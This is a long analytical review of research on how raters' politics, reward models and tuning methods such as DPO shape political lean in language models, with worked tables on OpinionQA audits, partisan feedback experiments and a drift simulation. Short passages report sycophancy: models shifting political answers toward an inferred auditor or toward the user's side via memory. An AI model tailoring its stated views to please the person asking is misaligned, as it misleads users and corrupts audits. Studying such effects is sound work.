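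The two accounts are therefore compatible. Pretraining could leave a model with an association, for example between sounding credible and sounding progressive, that has little effect until later training rewards credibility. This would explain how training on science and Wikipedia entries could produce a view on labour unions. If so, a developer who measured the lean before and after tuning would blame the tuning data, even though it contained no politics. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly, such as by repeating the truthfulness experiment on a model whose pretraining data leaned right.

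### How a left-leaning reward model can match Southerners best

Elle's audit seems to contradict all this, since the seven reward models she tested best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Differences between the models tested can explain at most part of the conflict, because one of the seven, UltraRM, was also one of the three public reward models that leaned left on TwinViews.

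The measures differ more. TwinViews tests which side gets more reward, whereas Elle tested which group's spread of opinion the rewards resemble. She gave each reward model 493 questions from OpinionQA, pairing each question with every possible answer, and turned the rewards into shares by dividing exp(reward) for each answer by the sum of exp(reward) over all answers to that question. She then compared these shares with each group's survey answers, using the same score as the original OpinionQA study.

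Suppose a question has four answers, from the most liberal to the most conservative, and a reward model scores them 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The shares are then about 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%. The table compares these shares with those of three invented groups.

| Group | Its answers, from most liberal to most conservative | Match with the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Committed liberals | 60%, 25%, 10%, 5% | 0.74 |
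| Committed conservatives | 5%, 10%, 25%, 60% | 0.66 |
| People of mixed opinions | 30%, 30%, 20%, 20% | 0.97 |

This reward model always ranks the more liberal answer higher, and it matches liberals better than conservatives. Yet it matches people with mixed opinions best, because its rewards for the answers are close together. If Southerners or people without degrees are more divided on the survey questions than other groups, the model could match them best for the same reason.

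Some of Elle's other results fit this explanation. People who identified with neither main party also matched well, and people with more extreme political ideologies matched badly. The original GPT-3's resemblance to poorer and less educated Americans may have had the same cause. The regional and educational results are less reliable than the headline suggests, because the seven models largely agreed on the order of income groups, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, but much less on the order of regions (0.45) and levels of education (0.42).

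For a developer tuning a language model, the ranking of the answers matters more than the spread. In the example, the most liberal answer scores only 0.3 higher than the most conservative one. With β = 0.1, reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of the liberal answer over the conservative one by exp(3), or about 20.

### What remains under a neutral answer

A model can also end up with no visible lean and still represent the difference between the parties. Tam examined the internal representations of the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with partisan completions and one with balanced completions. Each layer of a model represents the text it reads as a long list of numbers. Using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, Tam had found a direction among these numbers, in one layer of the tuned model, that separates Republican from Democratic tweets well. She then measured where her 84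 unfinished sentences fell along that direction.

The sentences ranged from −0.5 to 1.25 in the pretrained model, but only from −0.01 to 0.39 in the tuned model. Tam also broke the numbers down into thousands of simpler components and identified five that respond to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some of these were occasionally active in the pretrained model, but none was active in the tuned model on any of the 84 sentences.

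To test cause and effect, Tam strengthened individual components while the models wrote. With the anti-Biden component strengthened, the pretrained model called federal diversity programmes a joke, while the tuned model kept describing their aims. Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the model's partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to the output.

"Cuts" may be too strong, since in Tam's earlier work pushing the tuned model along the whole partisan direction did reverse its stance. The evidence also comes from a single model. A model needs to represent the difference between Republican and Democratic language to describe American politics accurately, so finding such a representation does not show that the model favours either party. The tuned model's average position was slightly on the Republican side, but Tam attributes this mostly to the tweets she used as a reference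 and to the formal, list-like style of the model's answers.

The structure matters because something else might activate it. Tam suggests that clues about a user's party could do so over a conversation. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tests six models for a related effect, comparing their answers to political questions with and without an introduction in which the user claims to be a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. It concludes that audits partly measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever seems to be asking, so some of a model's measured lean may reflect the researcher's presumed politics.

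### Reasoning back from a lean to the raters

Suppose a finished model gives a left-leaning answer to some question four times as often as a right-leaning one. Tuning ideally multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(gap/β), so very different rater panels can lead to this same ratio. The table uses β = 0.1.

| Reference model, left to right | Raters who prefer the left-leaning answer | Finished model, left to right |
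|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 53.5% | 4 to 1 |
| 4 to 1 | 50% | 4 to 1 |
| 16 to 1 | 46.5% | 4 to 1 |

In the last row, most raters preferred the right-leaning answer, and training on their judgements reduced the model's strong left lean without removing it. Readers therefore can't infer even the direction of the raters' preferences from the finished model's lean. For the same reason, a finished model with no lean would not prove that its panel was balanced.

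A developer who has kept the reference model can use its odds to calculate how far tuning moved them. The raters' judgements contribute to that shift, but so do their instructions, the candidate answers they saw and whatever came from the reward model's own base. Training a second reward model on the same judgements but a different base would show some of the base's effect. Rater-specific labels would show whether liberal and conservative raters disagreed about the answers. If they did not, a different political mix would have changed little. The developer can measure how much the raters' politics contributed only by changing the raters and keeping everything else the same.

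## Models trained on ratings from liberals, conservatives and other groups

Liberals and conservatives judge some texts differently. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social-media posts for offensiveness and racism. Conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did (a correlation of −0.37 between conservatism and the rating) and as less racist (−0.44). But they took more offence at posts that merely contained swear words, such as a complaint about mosquito bites (0.17). In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservatives also rated posts in African American English, a dialect that toxicity filters wrongly flag, as more offensive and more racist. Replacing liberal raters with conservative ones would therefore probably produce a filter that lets through more prejudiced posts but blocks more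 posts for swearing.

The makers of some hate-speech datasets chose raters for their liberal views, as Sap and colleagues note. The researchers also examined Perspective API, a widely used commercial system for scoring toxicity. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur 5.6% of the time if the two groups did not really differ). As with OpenAI's tuned models, the resemblance does not show who labelled the training data.

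Raters' politics seems to affect their answers less when they report what a text says than when they report their reaction to it. In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) asked 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States which position a party was taking in a sentence. When the sentence was explicit, such as one in which Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult, nearly everyone answered correctly, and raters ideologically far from the party did about as well as those close to it. Differences appeared only for vague sentences, such as one in which Republicans say that many immigrants are crossing the border. These differences were small, and their direction depended on the country and on what the researchers counted as a correct answer.

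Some descriptive tasks do show a main effect. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) found that raters' gender and political identity were associated with significantly different labels for American images and Dutch texts. It suggests adjusting labels for the rater's identity, weighting them to match a target population, or modelling the groups separately, all of which require rater-specific labels.

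### A thousand raters and seven models

Unlike these studies, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model trained on one political group's judgements with a model trained on another's. The 1,095 participants, recruited in the United States and Germany, each rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, stereotypical bias, and helpfulness. They gave 27,375 ratings in total, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

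All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile, including a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The answers came from an open model without safety filtering, so that raters would see some bad ones. The model wrote either without special instructions or in one of four roles: a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person, or someone promoting equality. The researchers chose 1,761 prompt-answer pairs from the results, and about three people rated each pair.

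The table compares the groups' ratings using odds ratios. Each figure is the odds that a member of the first group gives a higher rating, divided by the same odds for the second group. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Quality | Conservatives against liberals | Men against women | Black against white raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.94 | 0.82* | 1.02 |
| Emotional awareness | 1.27* | 1.01 | 1.44* |
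| Sensitivity and openness | 1.28* | 1.07 | 1.58* |
| Stereotypical bias | 1.04 | 0.79* | 1.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.11 |

Ali and colleagues found that conservatives' odds of agreeing that an answer was emotionally aware were 1.27 times those of comparable liberals. They describe this as conservatives finding the answers 27% more emotionally aware, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. If a liberal had a 40% chance of agreeing, a comparable conservative would have a 46% chance.

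Conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly in how they rated toxicity, which is surprising given the results on racist posts and swearing. The answers in this experiment contained both crude language and demeaning claims about women, so opposite tendencies may have cancelled out. The regression behind the table does not separate the two kinds of content.

The researchers then used DPO to tune seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They tuned one copy of each model on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness and another on the same number of ratings from conservatives. They did the same for white and Black raters. For women and men they used ratings of toxicity, because the two groups had differed in how they rated it. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then marked each tuned model's answers as emotionally aware or not, and scored their toxicity from 0 to 1.

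| Models compared | Trained on ratings of | Difference in emotional awareness | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 (p = 0.010) | Not significant (p = 0.500) |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 (p = 0.001) | Not significant (p = 0.880) |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | Not significant (p = 0.860) | −0.035 (p = 0.002) |

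GPT-4o-mini judged about five more answers in every hundred to be emotionally aware when the model giving them had been tuned on liberals' ratings. The difference is modest in absolute terms but less so compared with the effect of tuning itself, since tuning on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised the score by only 0.083 over the untuned models.

The liberal and conservative models compared for toxicity in the first row were both trained only on ratings of emotional awareness. The comparison therefore tests whether political differences in those ratings also affect how toxic the models are. The researchers did not train models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings of toxicity, so the result doesn't show whether such models would be equally toxic.

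Ali and colleagues conclude that a group's ratings affect only the quality that the group rated. But they also found that tuning on all raters' judgements of emotional awareness cut toxicity by about 0.146, so training on one quality did affect the other. This effect may have been similar whichever group supplied the ratings.

### Why generous raters can produce a lower-scoring model

Conservatives rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, but models trained on conservatives' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. The same reversal occurred with Black and white raters. Ali and colleagues attribute the shifts to differences in how groups evaluate harm and emotional quality, but they did not test why a group that gives higher ratings would produce a lower-scoring model. The explanation below is inferred from how DPO works.

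The researchers built each preference pair by marking the higher-rated answer as preferred, so the pairs depend only on the order of a group's ratings, not on how generous the group is overall. Suppose a distressed user could get one of three answers. Answer A responds to the distress, B is polite but formulaic, and C is dismissive. The table shows four invented sets of ratings for emotional awareness, from 1 to 5, and the preference pairs each set would yield.

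| Raters | A | B | C | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 2 | 1 | A over B, A over C, B over C |
| One point more generous throughout | 5 | 3 | 2 | A over B, A over C, B over C |
| Generous and easily satisfied | 5 | 5 | 3 | A over C, B over C |
| Generous, with different tastes | 4 | 5 | 3 | B over A, A over C, B over C |

Ratings from the second row would produce exactly the same model as ratings from the strict group. Ratings from the third row would train the model to avoid dismissive answers, but not to prefer the attentive answer to the formulaic one. Ratings from the last row would train it to prefer the formulaic answer. The raters in these last two rows gave higher marks than the strict group, but a strict judge would score the models trained on their ratings lower than the model trained on the strict group's.

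In the experiment, conservatives may have given high ratings so often that their ratings distinguished less between answers. Or they may have favoured answers in the voice of a Republican voter, which liberals marked down. The researchers could check the second possibility in their existing data by comparing the two groups' ratings for each role the model wrote in.

The scores also depend on the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which used one standard of emotional awareness for every model. A model will score better if the people whose ratings trained it share that standard. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time on average, so its scores are not arbitrary, but this does not show that conservatives would agree with it. They might have preferred the models trained on conservatives' ratings. The evidence shows that ratings from liberals and conservatives produced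 measurably different models and that GPT-4o-mini scored the liberal ones higher. It does not establish that the higher scores are improvements, as Ali and colleagues describe them.

### Votes, averages and rating scales

The same ratings also produced very different models depending on how the researchers handled disagreement between raters. Raters disagreed on a given quality for about 85% of the answers. The researchers tried five methods of handling this disagreement on the toxicity ratings from all groups together, and compared each tuned model with its untuned version.

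| Treatment of disagreement | Ratings or labels available for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating, breaking ties at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's judgement | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with unanimous ratings | About 260 | −0.039 |

The figure of 260 is estimated from the share of answers without disagreement. Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. They take this as evidence that disagreement is informative, and that votes and consensus filters weaken training by suppressing minority views.

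The amount of data can't explain most of the gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote, although keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many judgements to learn from. Averaging leaves one label per answer, just as voting does, and it achieved a reduction of 0.229. Data volume is a much better explanation for the failure of the consensus method, which discards some 85% of the answers. The researchers could have separated the effect of having less data from the effect of selecting for consensus by training on 260 answers chosen at random, but they didn't make this comparison.

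The result for averaging also weakens the argument about minority views. Averaging removes the record of disagreement, because ratings of 1, 3 and 5 become a 3, just as three ratings of 3 do. If preserving disagreement were what mattered, averaging should have done badly, but it performed about as well as keeping every rating. In both of these successful methods, every rater's judgement affects the result.

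When three people rate an answer on a five-point scale, a majority vote often produces no most common rating. If they rate it 1, 4 and 5, for example, the method picks one of those ratings at random. It also picks at random whenever an answer has only two raters and they disagree. This would explain why majority voting performed barely better than using a single rater. Voting might do considerably better with thirty raters per answer, or with a simple choice between toxic and non-toxic.

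DPO fits one model to all the pairs, including those that contradict each other, so keeping every rating does not produce a separate model for dissenters. The experiment therefore supports collecting and using several judgements per answer, but it provides little evidence of what a developer gains by knowing who made them.

The choice of rating scale had a smaller effect. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for binary ones. The researchers made the shorter scales by converting the original five-point ratings. They dropped neutral ratings from the binary scale, so some of the smaller reduction there may again come from having less data. Converting "agree" and "strongly agree" into the same label also creates ties, which DPO cannot learn from. Raters might think differently when asked a yes-or-no question, and converted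 ratings cannot capture that.

Only some of the figures allow a direct comparison between the effects of these technical choices and the effects of who the raters were. On toxicity, using every rating instead of the majority vote made a difference of 0.084, more than twice the 0.035 difference between models trained on women's and men's ratings. No model was trained on only one political group's toxicity ratings, so the same comparison can't be made for the raters' politics.

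Models trained on liberal and conservative ratings differed by 0.049 in emotional awareness. The researchers also compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the others. When they trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO raised emotional awareness by 0.084 and GRPO by 0.029. This difference of 0.055 is about the same as the gap between the liberal and conservative models.

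### How firmly the result belongs to the groups

Liberals and conservatives each disagreed a good deal among themselves about toxicity. Ali and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives.

*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) found even less agreement within political groups when raters judged whether comments on American cable-news videos were offensive. Alpha was 0.18 among Democrats, 0.14 among Republicans and 0.21 among independents. On a similar measure, Republicans agreed slightly more with people outside their party (0.15) than with one another. The same was true in a second dataset, of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, though agreement there was higher overall.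 Knowing a rater's party therefore does little to help predict how that person will judge a comment.

Because of this variety, the number of raters behind each model matters. Only 208 of the 1,095 participants called themselves conservative or rather conservative. They rated five answers each, which gave about 1,040 ratings of emotional awareness. The researchers gave both groups equal weight, so each liberal model also had at most that many. Each person rated a few of the 1,761 answers at random, so the two groups rated partly different answers. Some of the gap between the models could come from which conservatives took part and which answers they saw.

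The researchers pooled the results across all seven models, so the gap is unlikely to be peculiar to one model. But this does not solve the problem, because every conservative model learned from the same conservatives. The p-value of 0.010 therefore gives some confidence that other models would show the gap if trained on these ratings, but much less that a new sample of liberals and conservatives would reproduce it. Repeating the training on several random halves of each group would show how much the result depends on individual raters.

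The training comparison also does not separate the effect of raters' politics from the effects of their other characteristics. The regression on the ratings adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity and country, but training on equal numbers of ratings from each group does not, so a model trained on conservatives' ratings also learns from any other differences between those conservatives and the liberals. The label "conservative" also covers people with quite different politics, because the researchers placed Americans and Germans on one five-point scale. This puts a supporter of Germany's Christian Democrats in the same group as a Republican. The inconsistent results of the Dutch and American experiment on party positions are a reason to doubt that a rater's ideology has the same effect in every country.

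All seven models were versions without the usual safety restrictions, so their toxicity had further to fall than a typical commercial assistant's. Three scored between 24% and 32% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would give 25%. A stronger model might learn finer differences between the groups' preferences, or the ratings might change it less because of its earlier training.

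The experiment also did not measure political lean. Its prompts were about gender, and its judge scored only toxicity and emotional awareness. A model can respond carefully to a user's feelings while taking either side on abortion or taxes, so we cannot tell from the gap of 0.049 whether the models picked up their raters' political opinions along with their sense of what makes an answer considerate.

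## Copies of one model trained on Democratic or Republican preferences

Feedback from Democrats and Republicans can push two copies of the same model towards different political answers. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, using simulated raters built from opinion surveys. They also proposed that the process could reinforce itself. If Democrats and Republicans use different chatbots, and each chatbot learns from its own users, the chatbots could keep drifting apart. The training experiments give fairly good evidence that one-sided feedback moves a model in the expected direction. The drift over time comes from a simulation whose outcome depends on a quantity nobody has measured.

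### From survey answers to preference pairs

The preferences came from OpinionQA, the Pew survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used to compare models with the public. Törnberg and colleagues trained on the 500 available questions that divided the parties most. They measured division by taking the absolute difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who chose each answer, then halving the sum of these differences. The result is 0.5 in the invented example below, about how strict gun laws should be.

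| Option | Democrats | Republicans | Democratic share minus Republican share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: much stricter | 50% | 10% | +0.40 |
| B: somewhat stricter | 30% | 20% | +0.10 |
| C: as they are now | 15% | 40% | −0.25 |
| D: less strict | 5% | 30% | −0.25 |

The untuned model answers each multiple-choice question eight times. For example, it might choose A three times, B four times and C once. The researchers then draw 50 simulated raters for each copy. Each rater for one copy has a 90% chance of being a Democrat and a 10% chance of being a Republican, and these chances are reversed for the other copy.

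Each simulated Democrat or Republican prefers whichever of the model's answers has the most support in their party and rejects the one with the least, so here Democrats prefer A to C and Republicans prefer C to A. The copy with the mostly Democratic audience gets about 45 preference pairs with A over C and five with C over A, and the other copy gets the opposite. The researchers trained both copies with DPO and repeated the procedure five times for each model.

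Although 30% of Republicans favour option D, it never enters the training data because the model never wrote it. If the model had chosen B all eight times, neither copy would have learned anything from the question.

The simulated partisans are also far more uniform than real ones. One in ten Republicans in the example wants much stricter laws, but every simulated Republican rejects A. If raters chose between A and C in proportion to their party's survey answers, about 71% of the mostly Democratic audience and 26% of the mostly Republican one would prefer A, rather than 90% and 10%.

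### How far the copies moved apart

Törnberg and colleagues tested the copies on 160 other questions that divided the parties. Their first measure, choice divergence, is the share of questions on which the two copies choose different options.

The second measure, the directional political gap, also takes into account which copy chose the more Democratic answer. For each question, the researchers take the figure in the last column of the table above for the Democratic-trained copy's choice and subtract the figure for the Republican-trained copy's choice. They then average the results over all questions. If the Democratic-trained copy chooses A and the other chooses C, the question contributes 0.40 − (−0.25) = 0.65. If the Democratic-trained copy chooses B and the other chooses A, it contributes −0.30. Both cases count equally towards choice divergence, but in the second the Republican-trained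 copy chose the more Democratic answer, which is the reverse of the expected direction.

| Model | Choice divergence, main experiment | Choice divergence, gentler training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (Alibaba) | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 20.6% | Not tested |

The directional gap was positive in all five runs for each of the three models. If the direction were random, any one model would have five positive runs one time in 32.

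The gap was small, however. The researchers used it to set the learning speed in their simulation, and working back from those speeds gives a gap of 0.024 to 0.045 in one matched set of runs and about 0.012 under gentler training. By comparison, the gap would be 0.65 if the copies split as sharply as A and C on every question. The gap measures only the difference between the copies, so both could still lean left or both lean right.

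The gentler training went through the preference pairs once instead of twice and made adjustments a third as large. The size of the effect is unsurprising given the formula for DPO's ideal result. The researchers set β at 0.1, and 90% of one audience prefers A to C. Under that formula, a copy that began by writing A and C equally often would end up writing A about 3.5 billion times as often as C (9 to the power of 10). Real training stops far short of that, so the percentages in the table reflect the amount of training as well as the audiences' politics.

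Some of the divergence may have no political cause. Törnberg and colleagues did not train pairs of copies on feedback from the same audience, which would have shown how much two copies differ by chance. The nearest substitute is a single run with a smaller Qwen model, in which both copies received separate random draws of feedback from the whole population. Those copies chose different options on 3.8% of the questions, or about six out of 160, and the gentler training produced no more divergence than that.

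### Political answers that move without a direction

Training on data with no political content can also change a model's political answers. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to answer one question, about their favourite sports team. One copy learned from 98 answers naming teams from coastal states, and the other from 99 answers naming teams from the American South. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative, in line with the regions' reputations.

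Both copies then rated their agreement with nine political items from 0 to 9. Their ratings shifted from the original model's in mostly the same ways, with no overall political lean. Both copies supported abortion and the right to bear arms more than the original did. The original almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9, whereas the tuned copies occasionally gave it a 1. The copies also often gave 0 to ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, which the original rated at 5.

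When Terry asked the copies to explain their ratings, one response about a rating of 1 for gay marriage was that it should have been a 9, and some responses were gibberish. Terry suggests that the copies may have lost some coherence, or may simply have learned to state opinions, which the original model usually declined to do.

The directional gap is better evidence than choice divergence, because a general disturbance could make two copies disagree on many questions but would not make the Democratic-trained copy the more Democratic of the two in all 15 runs. Terry's experiment had only one run for each set of teams, but it also suggests that a loose cultural association with a party is not enough to make a model favour that party. Törnberg and colleagues, by contrast, trained directly on political opinions.

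### Issues left out of training

The copies might still have learned only about the issues in their training data. To test this, Törnberg and colleagues sorted the political questions into four areas: economics and welfare, foreign affairs, the workings of government and the media, and cultural issues such as immigration. They removed one area, trained the copies on 500 questions from the other three, and tested them on the missing area.

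The two Qwen copies chose different options on 39.8% of questions from the areas missing from their training, or 33.7% when the researchers changed the prompt format. The directional gap stayed positive in every run. In one format it was about two-thirds as large as after training on all four areas, and in the other it was more than four-fifths as large. Mistral's copies moved reliably in the expected direction mainly on economic questions. GPT-OSS's copies disagreed fairly often, but the direction varied with the issue and the format.

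These tests are small. Foreign policy had only eight usable questions but counts for a quarter of Qwen's average, so one question can shift that average by about three percentage points.

Even so, the Qwen result suggests that feedback on one issue can affect a model's opinions on another when the two tend to go together in American politics, as opinions on gun control and welfare do. The model may have learned this association in pretraining, as may the reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on facts. Qwen was the smallest of the three models, and the effect was less consistent in the other two, so there is little reason to assume that it grows with model size.

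All the answers were multiple-choice, and both the training preferences and the scores came from OpinionQA. The copies could differ less in ordinary conversation, since Tam found that a tuned model can write balanced text on issues where a forced choice might show which side it favours.

### More feedback and pooled feedback

Törnberg and colleagues varied the amount of feedback using a still smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The copies diverged on 20.6% of the test questions with 10 raters per question, 26.9% with 20, and 32.9% with 50. The questions stayed the same and the raters were no more partisan, so adding raters mostly meant more training on the same preferences.

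Each of these figures comes from a single run, and results varied considerably by chance. The first run in a separate series used the same set-up, with 20 raters per question, but produced a divergence of 31.9% instead of 26.9%. This five-point difference is nearly as large as the rise between 20 and 50 raters.

In the separate series, the researchers gradually replaced each copy's Democratic or Republican raters with raters drawn from the whole survey population. The middle column below is calculated from the proportions of each group. It shows the remaining difference between the two copies' feedback, as the percentage-point difference in the share of raters drawn specifically as Democrats.

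| Raters drawn from the whole population | Remaining difference between audiences | Choice divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 points | 31.9% |
| 25% | 60 points | 21.3% |
| 50% | 40 points | 16.9% |
| 75% | 20 points | 10.0% |
| All | 0 points | 3.8% |

Divergence between the copies fell roughly in proportion to the difference between their audiences. The directional gap fell from 0.057 with separate audiences to 0.009 with full pooling, where both copies drew on the same population and the remaining gap must be due to chance. The gap was slightly smaller at 75% pooling. The copies in that run still disagreed on one question in ten, but their disagreements had no clear political direction.

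### Whether users sort themselves by party

These results would matter for real chatbots only if different chatbots attracted politically different users. Törnberg and colleagues rely on an earlier experiment by five of the same six researchers for evidence that people choose by party. In that experiment, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one system, knowing that they would be paid for accuracy. Republicans chose Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, more often than Democrats did, and Democrats chose Anthropic's Claude more often. The parties' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the paid one.

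Overall, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before. The researchers' loyalty estimates imply that about 77% of people who saw the brand names did so, compared with about 65% of those who saw neutral labels, so some of the loyalty seems to be to the brand.

There is similar evidence from outside the laboratory. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) analysed about 1.67 million requests for fact-checks on the social network X. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of those who asked Perplexity, a rival chatbot.

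Actual sorting is much weaker than 90/10, however. If there are as many Democrats as Republicans and each of two models attracts half of the total, a difference of 19.9 points means that about 60% of Democrats choose one model and about 60% of Republicans choose the other. The models' audiences are then split 60/40 and 40/60. This 20-point difference is the same as in the row for 75% pooling, where the political direction had disappeared. One run with a tiny model is not conclusive, but it is the study's closest test of realistic audiences.

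The largest chatbot's audience can lean even less toward one party. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots, and that 44% of all adults use ChatGPT. About nine in ten chatbot users therefore use ChatGPT. A small chatbot could have a far more lopsided audience. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* reports that 8% of adults in the same survey use Grok and 6% use Claude.

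### Whether users would respond to the drift

Törnberg and colleagues call the self-reinforcing process the centrifugal alignment spiral. It requires that people sort themselves, that models learn from their users, and that the resulting differences affect which models people choose next. Nobody has tested the last step. The researchers suggest testing it by having people choose between the Democratic-trained and Republican-trained copies without knowing which is which.

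People choose by politics when the politics are easy to see. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) let about 290 Americans choose between two fact-checking chatbots. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but one had left-wing instructions and news sources and the other had right-wing ones. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-wing version, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-wing version. But participants based their choice on lists of example outlets, such as Mother Jones for one and Breitbart for the other. They did not have to detect a slant in the answers, as users of two slowly diverging chatbots would.

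Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that Convovo, a design studio, forced models to name a candidate in almost 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. The consumer apps refused to answer the same question, so their users may not see even a difference this large. The study gives no evidence that user feedback caused the difference.

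Users may not much want partisan answers. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Andrew Hall describes research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer in which Democrats preferred more left-wing answers and Republicans more right-wing ones, but both groups liked neutral answers most. If people's choice of chatbot and their feedback reflect these preferences, both would pull the models towards the centre.

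### What the simulation assumes

Törnberg and colleagues simulated what would happen if all the steps of the spiral did hold. They gave 5,000 users fixed political positions between −1 (left) and +1 (right), clustered around −0.4 and +0.4. Four AI models started close to 0. In each of 100 rounds, every user chose a model and was more likely to choose one nearby. Each model then moved according to

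new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

where z is the model's position and f is the average feedback from its users. Each user's feedback is their own position plus random noise. The number η, set at 0.05, controls how strongly a model responds to feedback, and λ, set at 0.01, how strongly developers pull it back towards the centre.

In the main simulation the models drifted apart, and a model that began slightly to the left or right of the others nearly always stayed on that side. The drift largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled users' feedback between models or gave every model the same average feedback.

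According to the formula, a model moves outward only if its users' average position is further from the centre than its own. In a simplified case with two models, one on each side of the centre, and every user at either −0.4 or +0.4, a small difference in a model's position can reverse its movement. If 60% of the right-leaning model's users are at +0.4 and 40% are at −0.4, its average feedback is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08. This pulls the model outward if it is at 0.05, but back towards the centre if it is at 0.10.

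The human experiment did not measure how far apart the four systems seemed to users, so Törnberg and colleagues tried both distances. The table shows the results of the simplified calculation for the two differences between the parties' choices in that experiment.

| Difference between parties' choices | Assumed distance of model from centre | Average feedback | Direction of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
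| 19.9 points | 0.05 | 0.08 | Outward |
| 19.9 points | 0.10 | 0.08 | Inward |
| 10.3 points | 0.05 | 0.04 | Inward |
| 10.3 points | 0.10 | 0.04 | Inward |

Only the settings in the first row start a spiral, and the main simulation uses roughly those settings. The researchers acknowledge that they lie near the upper end of their range, and that plausible settings fall on both sides of the boundary between spiral and no spiral. In a borderline case, a tendency to stick with the same model can start a spiral.

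Even in the first row, the result depends on the amount of training. The outward pull is 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015 per round, and the pull towards the centre is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. With gentler training, for which the fine-tuning experiments imply an η of about 0.018, the two pulls nearly cancel. The strength of the pull towards the centre is assumed, because developers have not disclosed what they do to restrain such drift.

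### Pooling as a remedy

A company could prevent its own models from diverging by combining all its users' feedback before training. But xAI and Anthropic have different users, and they would need an agreement to pool feedback. Törnberg and colleagues propose shared reference datasets, common evaluation standards and independent audits. They also see a role for policymakers, because companies have reasons to protect their data and please their existing users.

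Training rival models on the same feedback would not necessarily make them alike. The two copies in the pooling experiment began as the same model, whereas Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Gemma and Llama stayed different after training on identical preference data. Pooling also does not make a model neutral, because evenly divided feedback does not change its existing political lean.

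Someone must also decide whose preferences go into the pool and how much weight to give a minority's objections. A common pool might even narrow the range of opinion. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that models absorb users' beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn from the result, which entrenches those beliefs. It reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity in real usage data after the release of new GPT versions. These drops fit the hypothesis, though a new version also changes many other things.

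A single model trained on pooled feedback can also learn to answer Democrats and Republicans differently if the training examples identify the raters' party. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on a balanced mixture of preferences and named the user's party in each prompt. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19–24% of new questions, but Qwen did so for only 3–4%. This reversed the order in the main experiment, where Qwen's copies had diverged most and Mistral's least, though each model had only one training run here. Deployed chatbots may already adapt in a similar way. In preliminary results from the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), turning on ChatGPT's memory moved its answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's side.

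## Who writes the raters' instructions: xAI's tutors and OpenAI's public survey

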